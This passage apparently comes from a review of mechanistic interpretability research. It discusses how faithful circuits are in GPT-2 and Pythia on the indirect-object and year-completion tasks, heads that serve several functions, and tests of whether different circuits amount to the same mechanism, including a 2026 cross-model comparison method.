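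On the indirect-object task, a circuit with about 9% of the terms gave the same top token as the full model in 77% of cases. On the year-completion task, a circuit with about 5% of the terms did so in only 33%.

Name mover 9.6 appeared to have several functions. One direction separated names from words for actions. Another responded strongly to names, especially when they first appeared, and a third picked out the first token of the text. Other heads, including name mover 10.0, had a similar first-token direction, so the same function can appear in several heads.

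These labels are tentative because they describe only which tokens activate a direction, not how removing it would change the answer. Ahmad and colleagues say they haven't established each direction's causal role. The decomposition also forces the directions to be perpendicular, but the model's functions need not correspond to perpendicular directions.

Circuits made of learned features might avoid the problem of one head doing several jobs, but Makou and colleagues leave open whether such circuits are unique. They may not be, because features, like heads, add their contributions to the stream, and different sets of features could produce nearly the same total. The features also come from a separate training process, so the circuit depends on how they were trained.

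### One mechanism or several?

Chen and colleagues see their circuits as competing mechanisms, while Makou and colleagues see theirs as different descriptions of the same mechanism. Two circuits can describe the same mechanism if one includes optional edges that the other leaves out, or if one lists whole heads and the other lists individual connections.

A circuit's measured accuracy can depend greatly on whether the circuit is defined by components or by edges. When Makou and colleagues kept every output of the components in the strict core, instead of only the selected edges, accuracy in Pythia-1.4B rose by 85 percentage points. The selected edges between the core's heads and MLPs were insufficient for the task, even though the heads and MLPs were nearly sufficient.

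*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) gives further evidence for a common mechanism, from a model of protein sequences. The study corrupted the input in several ways and searched for a circuit each time. The smallest circuits lay largely inside the others, and circuits found with one kind of corruption were about as faithful when tested with another.

Researchers can separate the two readings by testing circuits on inputs where different algorithms would give different outputs. If the three-edge circuit in GPT-2 counts names, it should stop favoring the right name when both names occur twice. The full model still favored it in about three-quarters of such sentences. New inputs can also show that a circuit is incomplete, as when the reduced arithmetic model failed on sums in stories.

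Another test is to swap intermediate activations between the two circuits. If both follow the same steps, an activation from one should work at the corresponding step of the other. A further test is to remove one circuit from the intact model. If the other is an independent mechanism, it should keep working.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to compare two models' algorithms without first working out what they are. They create variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. They then check whether a model's activations resemble its own variant's more than the other model's. If both models use the same algorithm, the two outcomes should be equally likely, giving a score of 1. If a model always resembles its own variant more, the score is 0.

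They first tried this on transformers they had programmed to check whether a list contains every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Pairs of models that sorted the list in different ways scored 0.43 on average, while pairs in which one sorted and the other counted scored 0.01. On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 against each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

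The same comparison could be made between two circuits in one model, but it requires knowing which components are safe to change. If a task has several circuits, a component outside one circuit may belong to another.
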